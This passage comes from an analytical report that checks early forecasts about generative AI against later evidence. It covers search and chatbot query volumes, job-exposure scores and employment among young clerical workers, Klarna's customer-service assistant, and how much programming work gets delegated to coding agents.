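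Gartner's forecast of search volume was wrong. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in October 2026 that search queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. Google had also said in 2025 that queries were growing. Because Google handles about 90% of searches, total volume could have fallen by at most about 10% even if every other search engine had closed.

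Google does not publish the query counts behind these growth rates, so outsiders cannot check them. Gartner's forecast looks more accurate if a search that produces an AI answer no longer counts as "traditional", because by that definition traditional search may well have shrunk a great deal. But Gartner was warning marketers about losing search as a place to reach customers, and Google's search revenue, which is mostly advertising, still rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.35 billion.

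### Bing's and Google's shares

Market share figures usually come from the tracking company StatCounter. MPGone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages StatCounter's monthly figures by year.

| Share of searches | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, worldwide | 92.08% | 92.36% | 90.65% | 89.92% | 90.42% |
| Bing, worldwide | 3.20% | 2.98% | 3.75% | 4.03% | 4.85% |
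| Google, US | 87.21% | 88.57% | 87.72% | 86.10% | 85.39% |
| Bing, US | 6.91% | 6.64% | 7.38% | 7.98% | 9.53% |

Bing lost share in the year of its relaunch but has gained since, and its worldwide share reached a record 5.29% in September 2026. Google's share was 89.94% that month and 91.05% in October, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). Google's share can therefore move by more than a point in a month, which is more than half of what it has lost since 2022.

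Chat may not have caused all of Bing's gain. Bing has over 10% of desktop searches worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal, so its share on phones must be well under 1% for its overall average to be 4.85%. Desktop computers' share of web traffic in StatCounter's data rose from 39.4% in 2022 to 45.9% in 2026. That shift alone would add about 0.6 points to Bing's average, over a third of its 1.65-point gain. This estimate is rough because it uses all web traffic as a stand-in for searches. Bing was also gaining before it had a chatbot, and Hood told investors in 2023 that its share had risen for seven quarters in a row.

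StatCounter counts the visits that websites receive from search engines, not the searches themselves, so it misses searches that end on the results page. If an engine answers more questions on its own page, its use will therefore appear to fall even if people search on it just as much. The figures also exclude chatbots.

### AI answers inside Google

Google now offers AI Overviews, which are summaries above the usual links, and AI Mode, a separate view where users can ask follow-up questions, much as in ChatGPT. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, Google says AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode passed 1 billion within a year. Many users of AI Overviews never chose to use AI, since the summaries appear automatically. Colorlib cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that overviews appeared on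 about 48% of the Google queries it tracked in February 2026.

People who choose AI Mode write queries about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box to expand for long questions and accept pictures, videos and files. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), thinks Google wins by persuading people that they don't need to go elsewhere for AI answers. The evidence so far mostly supports this view, although Google's users may also have stayed out of habit.

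### Looking things up in ChatGPT

The share of ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classed as seeking information rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Because total messages also grew at least 5.7-fold, the number of information-seeking messages grew almost tenfold.

They call this category the closest substitute for web search because most of it is requests for facts about people, places and things, and the rest is questions about products to buy and recipes. In about 90% of the messages, users ask for an answer rather than a piece of work, and the messages are much more often personal than work-related. Two of the examples that Ockenden gave investors in 2023, a comparison of car seats and a substitute for eggs in a recipe, would fit this category.

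Practical guidance differs from search because the model fits the answer to the person and revises it as the conversation goes on. "What can I use instead of eggs?" has the same answer for nearly everyone, and a web page can supply it. A person is getting guidance when they explain that a guest is allergic to eggs and that their last cake came out dry, ask for a recipe, and then report that the new cake sank in the middle. A search engine's list of links does not change in response to that report. Ockenden's third example, a Paris hotel chosen to suit the traveler, is closer to this kind of request.

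The boundary affects estimates of how much searching ChatGPT has replaced. Before chatbots, the baker might have read five web pages and combined them, phoned a relative, or given up. ChatGPT replaces a Google search only in the first case.

OpenAI's estimate is high. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that its "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that Fry gave no Google figure, period or region. Fry also defined a search in two ways. One definition was anything a person would once have taken to a search engine, which requires guessing what the person would otherwise have done. The other, quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026), was any question for which ChatGPT searches the web, which it often does without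 being asked.

As a rough check, the usage study's figure of 18 billion messages a week for July 2025 is about 2.6 billion a day, compared with about 13.7 billion Google searches a day.

| Messages counted as searches | Per day | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information (21.3%) | 0.55 billion | 4% |
| Seeking information and practical guidance (49.6%) | 1.3 billion | 9% |
| All messages | 2.6 billion | 19% |

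Two outside estimates that Ehsan cites, 7.5% from seoClarity and 12% from Ahrefs, fall near the middle row. For information-seeking alone to reach a fifth of Google's volume, ChatGPT's total messages would have to be about five times their July 2025 level. Weekly users have grown only from 700 million to 1.2 billion since then, so each user would have to send about three times as many messages. Fry was probably also counting much of what Chatterji and colleagues call practical guidance.

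Even the lowest outside estimate would make ChatGPT a larger search product than Bing, whose September share works out at about 6% of Google's.

### Visits to websites

Publishers depend on search engines to send them readers, and an answer on the results page removes much of the reason to click. Searchlab cites a finding by the research company SparkToro that 68% of American Google searches ended without a click between January and April 2026. This figure does not isolate the effect of AI, because people have long read things like the weather or a football score on the results page without clicking.

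In most regions, search engines' share of publishers' page views was lower than a year earlier, and in North America it was 12%. Southern (2026) reports these figures, from the audience measurement company Chartbeat, in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. Southern warns that a lower share does not prove that search sent fewer readers, since visits from other sources may have grown.

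Google answers that its search engine sends "billions of clicks to sites every day", as executives said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). That is consistent with SparkToro's figure, because if about a third of 13.7 billion daily searches lead to a click, the total is over 4 billion. Publishers could still be losing visits. If, to use invented numbers, searches rose by 10% while the proportion leading to a click fell from 40% to 32%, visits would fall by 12%, although Google could truthfully report record use. The decline in search's share of page views makes such a loss likely, but its size remains uncertain.

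### Why Google kept the market

Microsoft correctly predicted that people would use chatbots for factual questions, which they do in very large numbers, and for the more personal requests that Ockenden described. It was also right that people would use a search engine with a chatbot inside it, but the one most people use is Google. Ockenden had expected early gains among Windows users, whereas the people who moved some of their questions elsewhere mostly went to ChatGPT, made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

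On the day of the launch, Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs noted that at least half a dozen well-funded projects were building similar models, so perhaps everyone would have the technology and nobody would gain much from it. Hood answered that few companies had invested at Microsoft's scale. Google was one of those few, and it already had the users. The forecast gave too little weight to how quickly an established company could copy a feature, as with the software companies that surprised Sequoia.

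Hood was right that cost put Google at a disadvantage. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in October 2026 that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, and growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Ockenden had expected better-targeted ads to bring in more money. Google accepted the lower earnings rather than let users leave, and it could afford to because its search business was still growing.

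Gartner was mainly wrong about pace and scale. Antin treated each question to a chatbot as one taken from a search engine, which assumes that people have a fixed number of questions. ChatGPT and Google grew at the same time, which suggests that they do not. When getting an answer takes less effort, people ask things they would not have bothered to look up, and some of the new questions go to Google. Pichai says that people who use Google's AI features search more. He has an interest in saying so, and people who search a lot may be the ones who try new features, but the overall growth in queries is consistent with his claim.

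## Office jobs and customer service

Microsoft and Gartner started from a product that people already used and guessed what would replace it. The economists who wrote about office work in 2023 started from a list of the tasks that make up each occupation, judged whether a language model could help with each one, and added up the answers. This method covers the whole economy, and researchers can apply it before anyone has tried the technology on the tasks. But it doesn't show who will use a model for those tasks, or when.

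### Scoring a job task by task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper scored the tasks in O*NET, a database that then listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations and that Anthropic later used for its Economic Index. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse, meaning that the person receiving the work would not notice the model's help or would not care.

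Eloundou and colleagues gave each task a score called β. A task scored 1 if a model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if someone would first have to build additional software around the model, and 0 if neither would be enough. They gave half credit for the middle group because building the software takes further investment.

A job's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Consider an invented office job. The worker spends half the week drafting letters, which a model can speed up by itself. Another 30% goes on updating customer records, which a model could do if someone connected it to the database. The last 20% goes on greeting visitors. The job's exposure is

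0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

If every exposed task only just met the threshold, the worker would save 25% of the week with the model alone, and 40% once somebody had built the software. The 65% figure is neither the share of the job that AI could do nor the share of time it would save.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in occupations where at least half were. A model alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks. With additional software, that share was between 47% and 56%, so most of the potential depended on products that did not yet exist. Higher-paid jobs were generally more exposed.

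The raters were GPT-4, the authors, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The human raters knew the models well but had not worked in most of the occupations, a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged. On the β scale, they agreed with GPT-4 on about two-thirds of the ratings. Disagreements tended to involve tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, and tasks where rules or custom call for human judgment or empathy, such as counseling. Some results were odd; for example, barbers came out as fairly exposed.

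### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Later that month, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They selected 13 of the 39 general work activities in O*NET, such as processing information and scheduling, and assumed that AI could do them up to a middling level of difficulty, which included reviewing a budget but not studying international tax law. They also assumed that AI could not automate jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labor.

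On these assumptions, about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to some automation, and AI could do about a quarter of all current work. The share was highest in office and administrative support, at 46%, followed by legal work at 44%. It was 29% for computer and mathematical jobs, one point above farming, fishing and forestry. The 13 activities included explaining and translating code but not writing it, which may be why the bank ranked programmers so low. Programmers later became the occupation that Claude covers most.

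The 300 million figure adds up parts of many jobs. To illustrate what might happen to whole jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where at least half of the work was exposed. By their estimate, 7% of American workers held such jobs, another 63% would work alongside AI, and 30% would be unaffected. They expected most displaced workers to find other jobs eventually.

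McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, from June 2023, valued 63 possible business uses at $2.6–4.4 trillion a year. About three-quarters of that value came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. McKinsey's total rose to $6.1–7.9 trillion when it included productivity gains across other knowledge work.

McKinsey also modeled when employers would automate work, taking into account the time needed to build the software, its cost compared with wages, and how quickly technologies usually spread. In its scenarios, half of the activities workers performed in 2023 would be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, compared with 2053 in its previous estimate. Of the three forecasts, only McKinsey's gave dates for adoption.

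### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, compared the 2023 scores with what people do with Claude. They work at Anthropic and had access to data from four editions of its Economic Index. About 97% of the use they observed was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 0.5 or 1. Comparing each rating's share of use with its share of tasks is a better test of how well the ratings predicted use.

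| Rating in 2023 | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (model alone) | about 15% | 68% |
| 0.5 (model with added software) | 32–42% | 29% |
| 0 (neither) | 44–53% | 3% |

If people had used Claude equally for every task in the database, about half of the use would have been on tasks rated 0. Some of the raters' success was guaranteed, because a chatbot cannot prune a tree. But they also picked out a group of about one in seven tasks that later accounted for two-thirds of use.

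People have not used Claude for many of the tasks rated feasible. To measure how many, Massenkoff and McCrory defined a score for each job called observed exposure. A task counts toward the score only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use for that task. Fully automated use counts in full, and augmentative use counts half. The score is the average over the job's tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

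Suppose people in the logs for the invented office job use Claude to draft letters, but always work on them together with it. Nobody has connected a model to the customer database. Observed exposure is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against a theoretical 0.65. If the employer let the model write and send the letters on its own, observed exposure would double to 0.5, even though the model's abilities had not changed.

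For computer and mathematical jobs, observed exposure was 33% and theoretical exposure 94%. Part of this gap comes from the weighting. If people used Claude for every task in a job but always worked with it rather than handing the task over, observed exposure would be only 50%. The logs also exclude these workers' use of ChatGPT and other companies' models, so AI may be involved in more than a third of their work.

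Massenkoff and McCrory illustrate the rest of the gap with a health care task, authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues gave it the top score. Massenkoff and McCrory think the score was reasonable but have never seen Claude do the task. They suggest that feasible tasks may be missing from the logs because the models have limitations that the ratings missed, the law restricts the task, the task needs particular software, or a person has to check the result. Several of these reasons probably apply to drug refills. A model can draft the authorization in seconds, but a clinic still needs a link to its records and someone with the legal authority to approve the prescription.

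### Which workers took it up

Because Claude's logs cannot show which occupations use AI most, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) compares exposure scores with a representative survey that asks American workers whether they use generative AI at work. The survey had enough respondents for 141 of the scored occupations. Adoption averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%, with 81% among computer programmers and 11% among maids and housekeepers.

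Dominski and colleagues also built their own scores, which change as AI improves. They split the O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate each one at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), and with agents. The ratings combined the time AI could save, whether it could finish the subtask without a person, and whether people kept an advantage, for example because the work required physical presence or trust. They compared these scores with two from 2023, one by Eloundou and colleagues that gives full credit to tasks needing added software, and one by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans.

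| Exposure measure | Correlation with reported adoption |
|---|---|
| Level before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Level with chatbots | 0.40 |
| Level with reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Level with agents | 0.57 |
| Change from before generative AI to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | 0.73 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 1 means that the score predicted adoption perfectly, and 0 that it had no linear relationship with adoption. Changes in Dominski and colleagues' scores predicted adoption better than the scores' levels did. They explain that a level includes lasting features of the work, such as how digital and analytical it is, and that older machine learning could already do some of that work. That technology needed specialists and spread to few workplaces. The change in score excludes what was already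 possible and leaves what the new models added.

Suppose a payroll clerk's job scored 30 before generative AI and 60 with agents, while a copy editor's scored 10 and then 55. The clerk's job still scores higher, but the editor's score rose by 45 points and the clerk's by only 30. Payroll software has done part of the clerk's work for years, whereas a model that can rework a paragraph gives the editor a new reason to use a chatbot.

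The score by Eloundou and colleagues is also a level, yet it did about as well as the changes. One likely reason is that their raters asked what a language model would add, so the capabilities of older machine learning did not raise the score. This result is also more impressive because people and GPT-4 produced the score in 2023, before most of this adoption. The three models that rated the four stages ran in 2026 and could have picked up some information about who had adopted AI. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between occupations. But the survey records only whether people use AI at work, so a good correlation does not show that they use it for the tasks the raters had in mind.

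### Fewer young workers in clerical jobs

Dominski and colleagues then asked whether employment had changed in the occupations where exposure rose most. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of the official US unemployment rate, to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They found no significant difference in total employment or overall unemployment between occupations with larger and smaller increases in exposure.

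Among workers under 30, however, employment fell by about 8% for each additional standard deviation of the rise in exposure. A standard deviation is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. The fall was steepest among young people without a college degree, at about 10%. When Dominski and colleagues ran the same test on the years before ChatGPT, they found almost no relationship. Comparisons ending in 2025 showed a fall of only 3–5%, so the larger figure depends on the first two quarters of 2026.

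Office and administrative support jobs employ 13% of young workers but accounted for 42% of the estimate. Customer service representatives alone accounted for about a quarter of the estimate. Computer and mathematical jobs, where exposure rose most, accounted for 2%. Part of the estimate comes from jobs with little exposure to AI, because employment in occupations such as nursing held up while clerical employment fell.

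Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners rather than laying off those they had. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

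Several economists whom Dominski and colleagues cite doubt that AI is the cause. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais attribute about two-thirds of the rise in joblessness among young graduates to remote work. Beginners are harder to train remotely, and the jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler find that the apparent effect of AI shrinks, and often loses statistical significance, once they account for remote work. Frank and colleagues argue that the market for jobs exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT. Fairlie and Wu find no rise in unemployment among recent graduates through the summer of 2026. Studies of official records in the Nordic countries also find little effect on young workers.

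Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation. When they accounted for the change in each occupation's share of remote workers, the estimate barely changed. When they also accounted for the initial share, it shrank by between a third and a half and became much less certain. They found a fall of similar size when they replaced their own scores with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They do not claim to have identified the causal effect of AI, and their finding that the effect grew in early 2026 rests on too little data to attribute the growth to agents. AI probably explains some of the fall in young clerical workers, but it is not yet clear from the data how much.

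### Klarna's assistant

Customer service was a natural candidate for automation because requests arrive in writing, many of them repeat, and companies already measure how long each one takes. McKinsey listed customer operations first among the four main functions in its forecast, and Goldman Sachs put the broader category of office support at the top of its ranking.

The Swedish payments company Klarna soon seemed to confirm these forecasts. On February 27, 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant running on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfying customers as well as human agents did. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant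 to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. Fortune (2024) reported that the apparent success had changed the company's hiring in ways that disadvantaged non-engineers.

The figure of 700 expressed the assistant's workload as an equivalent number of agents, not the number of people who had left. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 agents gives about 3,300 each a month. An agent working 160 hours a month would have just under three minutes per conversation, far less than the 11 minutes customers had previously needed. Agents may have handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes may have included waiting, and the assistant may have taken mainly the quick questions.

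Klarna partly changed course in May 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had claimed in February that AI could already do every job that people do. According to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg in May that cost had counted for too much in the company's decisions and that the result was "lower quality". He called investment in human support the way forward. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which people would work remotely, logging in much as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it was then hiring through outside companies. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

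This was a smaller reversal than it sounded. Klarna kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, with an exception for the freelance agents. Less than two weeks later, March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had clarified that the company was not giving up on AI in support. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, about a fifth more than two years earlier, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra also reports that AI answers the easy questions while people serve valued customers.

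The numbers fit that division. If "a few thousand" outsourced agents meant 2,000 to 3,000, the assistant's work, equivalent to that of 700 agents, would be about a fifth to a quarter of the total. People would still be doing most of the work, even though the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats. The comparison is rough, because the figures are a year apart and the outsourced agents may also have answered phones.

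Klarna's complaint about quality is also relevant to the exposure scores, because under the 2023 rules a task counted as exposed only if the customer would not notice or care that a model had helped. A customer asking about a payment date might not care, but one disputing a fraudulent purchase may care a great deal. The rule allowed for this difference, but raters who had never worked in customer service had to guess how often it would matter.

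Evidence from outside Klarna also points to a large shift. Customer service representatives ranked second, after programmers, on Massenkoff and McCrory's list of the most covered occupations. Customer service use increasingly comes through the API, which suggests that companies are building models into their own support systems. According to Dominski and colleagues, customer service accounts for 35% of the loss of young workers in the quarter of occupations whose exposure rose most.

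### Potential and prediction

One defense of the 2023 scores is that nobody offered them as a timetable, so coverage of 33% three years later does not refute them. Eloundou and colleagues wrote in their abstract, "We do not make predictions" about when such models would develop or how fast people would adopt them. Hatzius and colleagues said the timing of a productivity boom was hard to predict, noting that the booms following the electric motor and the personal computer had begun about 20 years after the inventions. They left their estimates out of the bank's baseline forecasts.

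The defense holds for the scores, but it covers less of the text that accompanied them. Eloundou and colleagues predicted that the economic effect of language models would keep growing even if nobody improved the models further. Nobody can now test that prediction, because the models did improve. They also expected people to adopt AI first and most where it saved a lot of time, and the concentration of Claude use on the top-rated tasks supports this.

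The forecasts did well at predicting what people would use AI for. The 2023 ranking of tasks still identifies much of the work that people bring to AI, and customer service became a major use, as McKinsey expected. The main error was Goldman Sachs's low score for computer work.

Eloundou and colleagues were right that the model alone would have only part of the effect. Customer service changed when companies built software that connected the model to their own systems. The forecasts did not predict who would build that software, or how long it would take in places such as clinics, where connecting the model is only one of the obstacles.

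The forecast that AI would reach well-paid knowledge workers first was also fairly accurate. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs earned 47% more on average than those in jobs with no observed exposure, and were far more likely to hold graduate degrees.

The forecasts were mostly unspecific about scale and timing. Eloundou and colleagues gave no date, and Goldman Sachs predicted a ten-year boost to productivity that would start only after about half of businesses had adopted the technology. McKinsey's window runs from 2030 through at least the late 2050s.

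The forecasts were least accurate about consequences. Massenkoff and McCrory note that an earlier study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, yet most of those jobs were still growing a decade later. Exposure to AI has also been only loosely related to job losses so far. Goldman Sachs expected replacement in both office and legal work, but in Dominski and colleagues' data, employment among young people fell in office jobs and held up in legal ones. In the highly exposed occupations where young people lost ground, full-time employment rose among college graduates aged 30 to 49. The 2023 reports drew attention to well-paid professionals, but the clearest losses so far are among people under 30 without a degree, who might once have started out in customer service.

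## Programming

Programming had a modest place in the early forecasts. McKinsey listed it among the four business functions where it expected generative AI to add the most value, but Goldman Sachs ranked computer work far below office work. In Sequoia Capital's 2022 essay, code generation came third of eight applications, after two kinds of writing and just ahead of art. But by then more than a million programmers had already tried a product that generated code, so forecasters had more evidence about programming than about most other uses.

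### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose website hosts software projects, began selling Copilot in June 2022 for $10 a month, after a year-long trial with 1.2 million developers. Copilot is a code editor extension that suggests the next line, or sometimes a whole function, as a programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. GitHub (2022) wrote that, in files where Copilot was switched on, it was producing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, and that the company expected this share to rise.

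Sequoia repeated the number as nearly 40% of code in projects where Copilot was installed, without saying that it applied only to popular languages. GitHub (2022) later gave the June figure as 27%, apparently an average over all languages, and the new figure as 46%. The share did rise, but it started lower than Sequoia's readers would have thought.

GitHub also found that developers accepted only 26% of Copilot's suggestions, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*. The two results are compatible. Copilot makes suggestions constantly, and some are many lines long, so a programmer can ignore three out of four and still end up with a file that Copilot largely wrote. Neither number measures how much time programmers saved.

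### A billion programmers

Sequoia predicted that tools like Copilot would make programmers much more productive in the near term. It also said the "even bigger opportunity" might be to let consumers write software, because "learning to prompt may become the ultimate high-level programming language". High-level languages hide details of the machine from the programmer, and on this view plain English would hide the details that remain.

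Sequoia Capital took both ideas further in later essays. In *Developer Tools 2.0*, the firm suggested that Copilot might be "just the opening salvo" in a change to how software engineers work. In *The Next Billion Developers*, it asked whether AI could help increase the number of developers from about 100 million to a billion, and argued that the economic impact could rival that of artificial general intelligence.

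Unlike some investors, the venture capital firm a16z did not expect newcomers to gain most. It thought programmers were much more likely to fill their apps with generated images than artists were to build apps without programmers. It reasoned that generated images were already good enough for many purposes, which implied that generated code was not.

### Four percent, a third and a half

Measurements of how much people use AI for programming differ by a factor of more than ten.

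| Where | What the researchers counted | When | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages | June 2025 | 4.2% |
| Claude's chat service | Conversations | February 2026 | 35% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | Late 2025 | Over 50% |

The HBS AI Institute at Harvard remarked that programming's 4.2% share of messages surprised people who had been reading about coding tools. The share is small, but it amounts to roughly 750 million of the 18 billion messages people were sending each week by then.

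Part of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude exists because Claude has long been popular with programmers, while ChatGPT has drawn a much broader public. Fortune (2025) compared ChatGPT's 4.2% with Claude's 36% in the same summer, so the dates do not explain the difference. The definitions also differ. OpenAI has a topic called computer programming, whereas Anthropic matches conversations to the tasks of computer and mathematical occupations, which are mostly but not only coding.

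Programmers also moved to other products. Technical help, the ChatGPT category that includes programming, fell from 12% to 5% of messages, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of the 2025 usage study. Total messages grew at least 5.7-fold over about the same period, so technical messages still more than doubled. A programmer who switches to an assistant inside a code editor, or to a coding agent, is no longer counted in these statistics, because OpenAI's figures for individual users leave out Codex.

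Anthropic can observe such a move because it sells a chat service and also records the API traffic that Claude Code generates. Its March 2026 report found that coding was shifting from chat to the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% in chat. The direction is plausible, but the size of the fall in chat is doubtful. If the share in chat fell by 18% to 35%, it would have been about 43% in August, but Fortune quoted 36%, and Anthropic's own figure for November was 34%.

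The rise in coding's share of API traffic may not mean that more people are coding. Claude Code splits a piece of work into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each one as a separate task.

### OpenRouter's tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, gives the highest figure. It reports that programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% by late November. Staff of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models from different companies through one connection, wrote the study with authors from a16z.

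The study used records of each request's time, length and chosen model, without access to what users typed. Its topic labels came from OpenRouter, which had labeled about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. OpenRouter sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each of those prompts to a Google service that sorts text by topic, and the study excluded low-confidence labels.

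This design probably inflates programming's share. Aubakirova and colleagues exclude unclassifiable prompts from most of their analyses, which raises the share of everything else. In a coding agent's request, the first 1,000 characters may also be the agent's standing instructions rather than the user's question, so someone who writes a report with a coding tool could count as a programmer. Consistent labels began only in May 2025, so the starting figure of 11% can hardly describe the first months of the year, and the rise probably took about half a year.

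The study covers only usage through OpenRouter, which leaves out ordinary use of ChatGPT and Claude and use by companies that buy directly from a model's maker. It is a good record of what developers and enthusiasts do when they can pick any model, but it does not represent the public well.

Even on OpenRouter, programming is less dominant by number of requests. The study found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming uses half of the tokens, and a programming request is 3.5 times as long as any other, its share of requests is

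1 / (1 + 3.5) ≈ 22%

Coding requests are long because they include code the model needs. They often exceeded 20,000 tokens of input, while the length of other requests barely changed. Agents increase the total further because they usually send the model a new request after each action, with the relevant code and the task history attached. If an agent takes ten actions to carry out a one-sentence instruction, and each request contains 20,000 tokens, the model processes 200,000 tokens.

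*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in OpenAI's data on its customers. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens that individual users received. The average Codex user therefore received at least twenty times as much text from Codex as the average user received from ChatGPT. In business accounts, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output tokens.

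In 2022, a forecaster would have been right to rank coding low by how many people would use AI for it, but should have ranked it first by how much computing power it would use, at least among developers.

### From suggestions to whole tasks

The shift in products also changed what programmers ask for. Suppose an online form wrongly rejects some postal codes. With the 2022 version of Copilot, the programmer would find the faulty file, begin typing a correction and accept a suggested line. With a chatbot, the programmer would paste in the function and the error message, then copy the answer back. With an agent, the programmer describes the problem in a sentence, and the agent searches the project, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

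Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how far people hand programming work over to Claude. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed its decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session had about four rounds, and in each round Claude took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words on average.

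Only 25% of sessions were for writing new code. Another 26% were for fixing code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning or understanding a system, 13% for analysis or documents, and 5% for testing code or coordinating other agents. GitHub's 2022 figure described who typed the code, which is one part of a programmer's job. Copilot could help with that part, while agents are now also used for the work around it.

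Over the seven months, sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. Sessions for operating software, including deploying and monitoring programs, grew from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together roughly doubled to about 20%. The smaller share of repair sessions could mean that the models made fewer mistakes, or that agents increasingly fixed their own mistakes during sessions that had another purpose. The study's data cannot be used to determine which explanation is correct.

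The product accounts for much of the difference in delegation. In its mid-2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork products for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average across all conversations. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. For example, a blog post typically takes many exchanges in chat but one prompt in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that all used Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet, so a stronger model does not fully explain the difference. However, people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate.

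Users are also delegating larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request to Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This measure overstates the growth in task size if people also sent more requests, because each extra request is another chance to send a large one. Higher volume alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise, but the size of the typical request grew by less than that.

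Most users have not reorganized their work around agents. About two-thirds of individual and business users never ran two Codex tasks at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. Among OpenAI's staff, only about one in ten kept to a single task at a time, and more than a quarter ran five or more. The staff have no usage limits, receive training and work closely with the people who build the product, so their usage is evidence that working this way is possible, but not that other users will do it.

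Programming was a good place for delegation to begin because, as Johnston and colleagues point out, its results are useful, valuable and comparatively easy to verify. A test suite can show within minutes whether a postal code form works, and the agent can read the results itself, whereas a marketing plan has no comparable test.

### Do people who can't program now write software?

Anthropic's model inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of Claude Code sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a programming job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. Software workers were the largest group. Among other occupations, management, sales and legal grew fastest.

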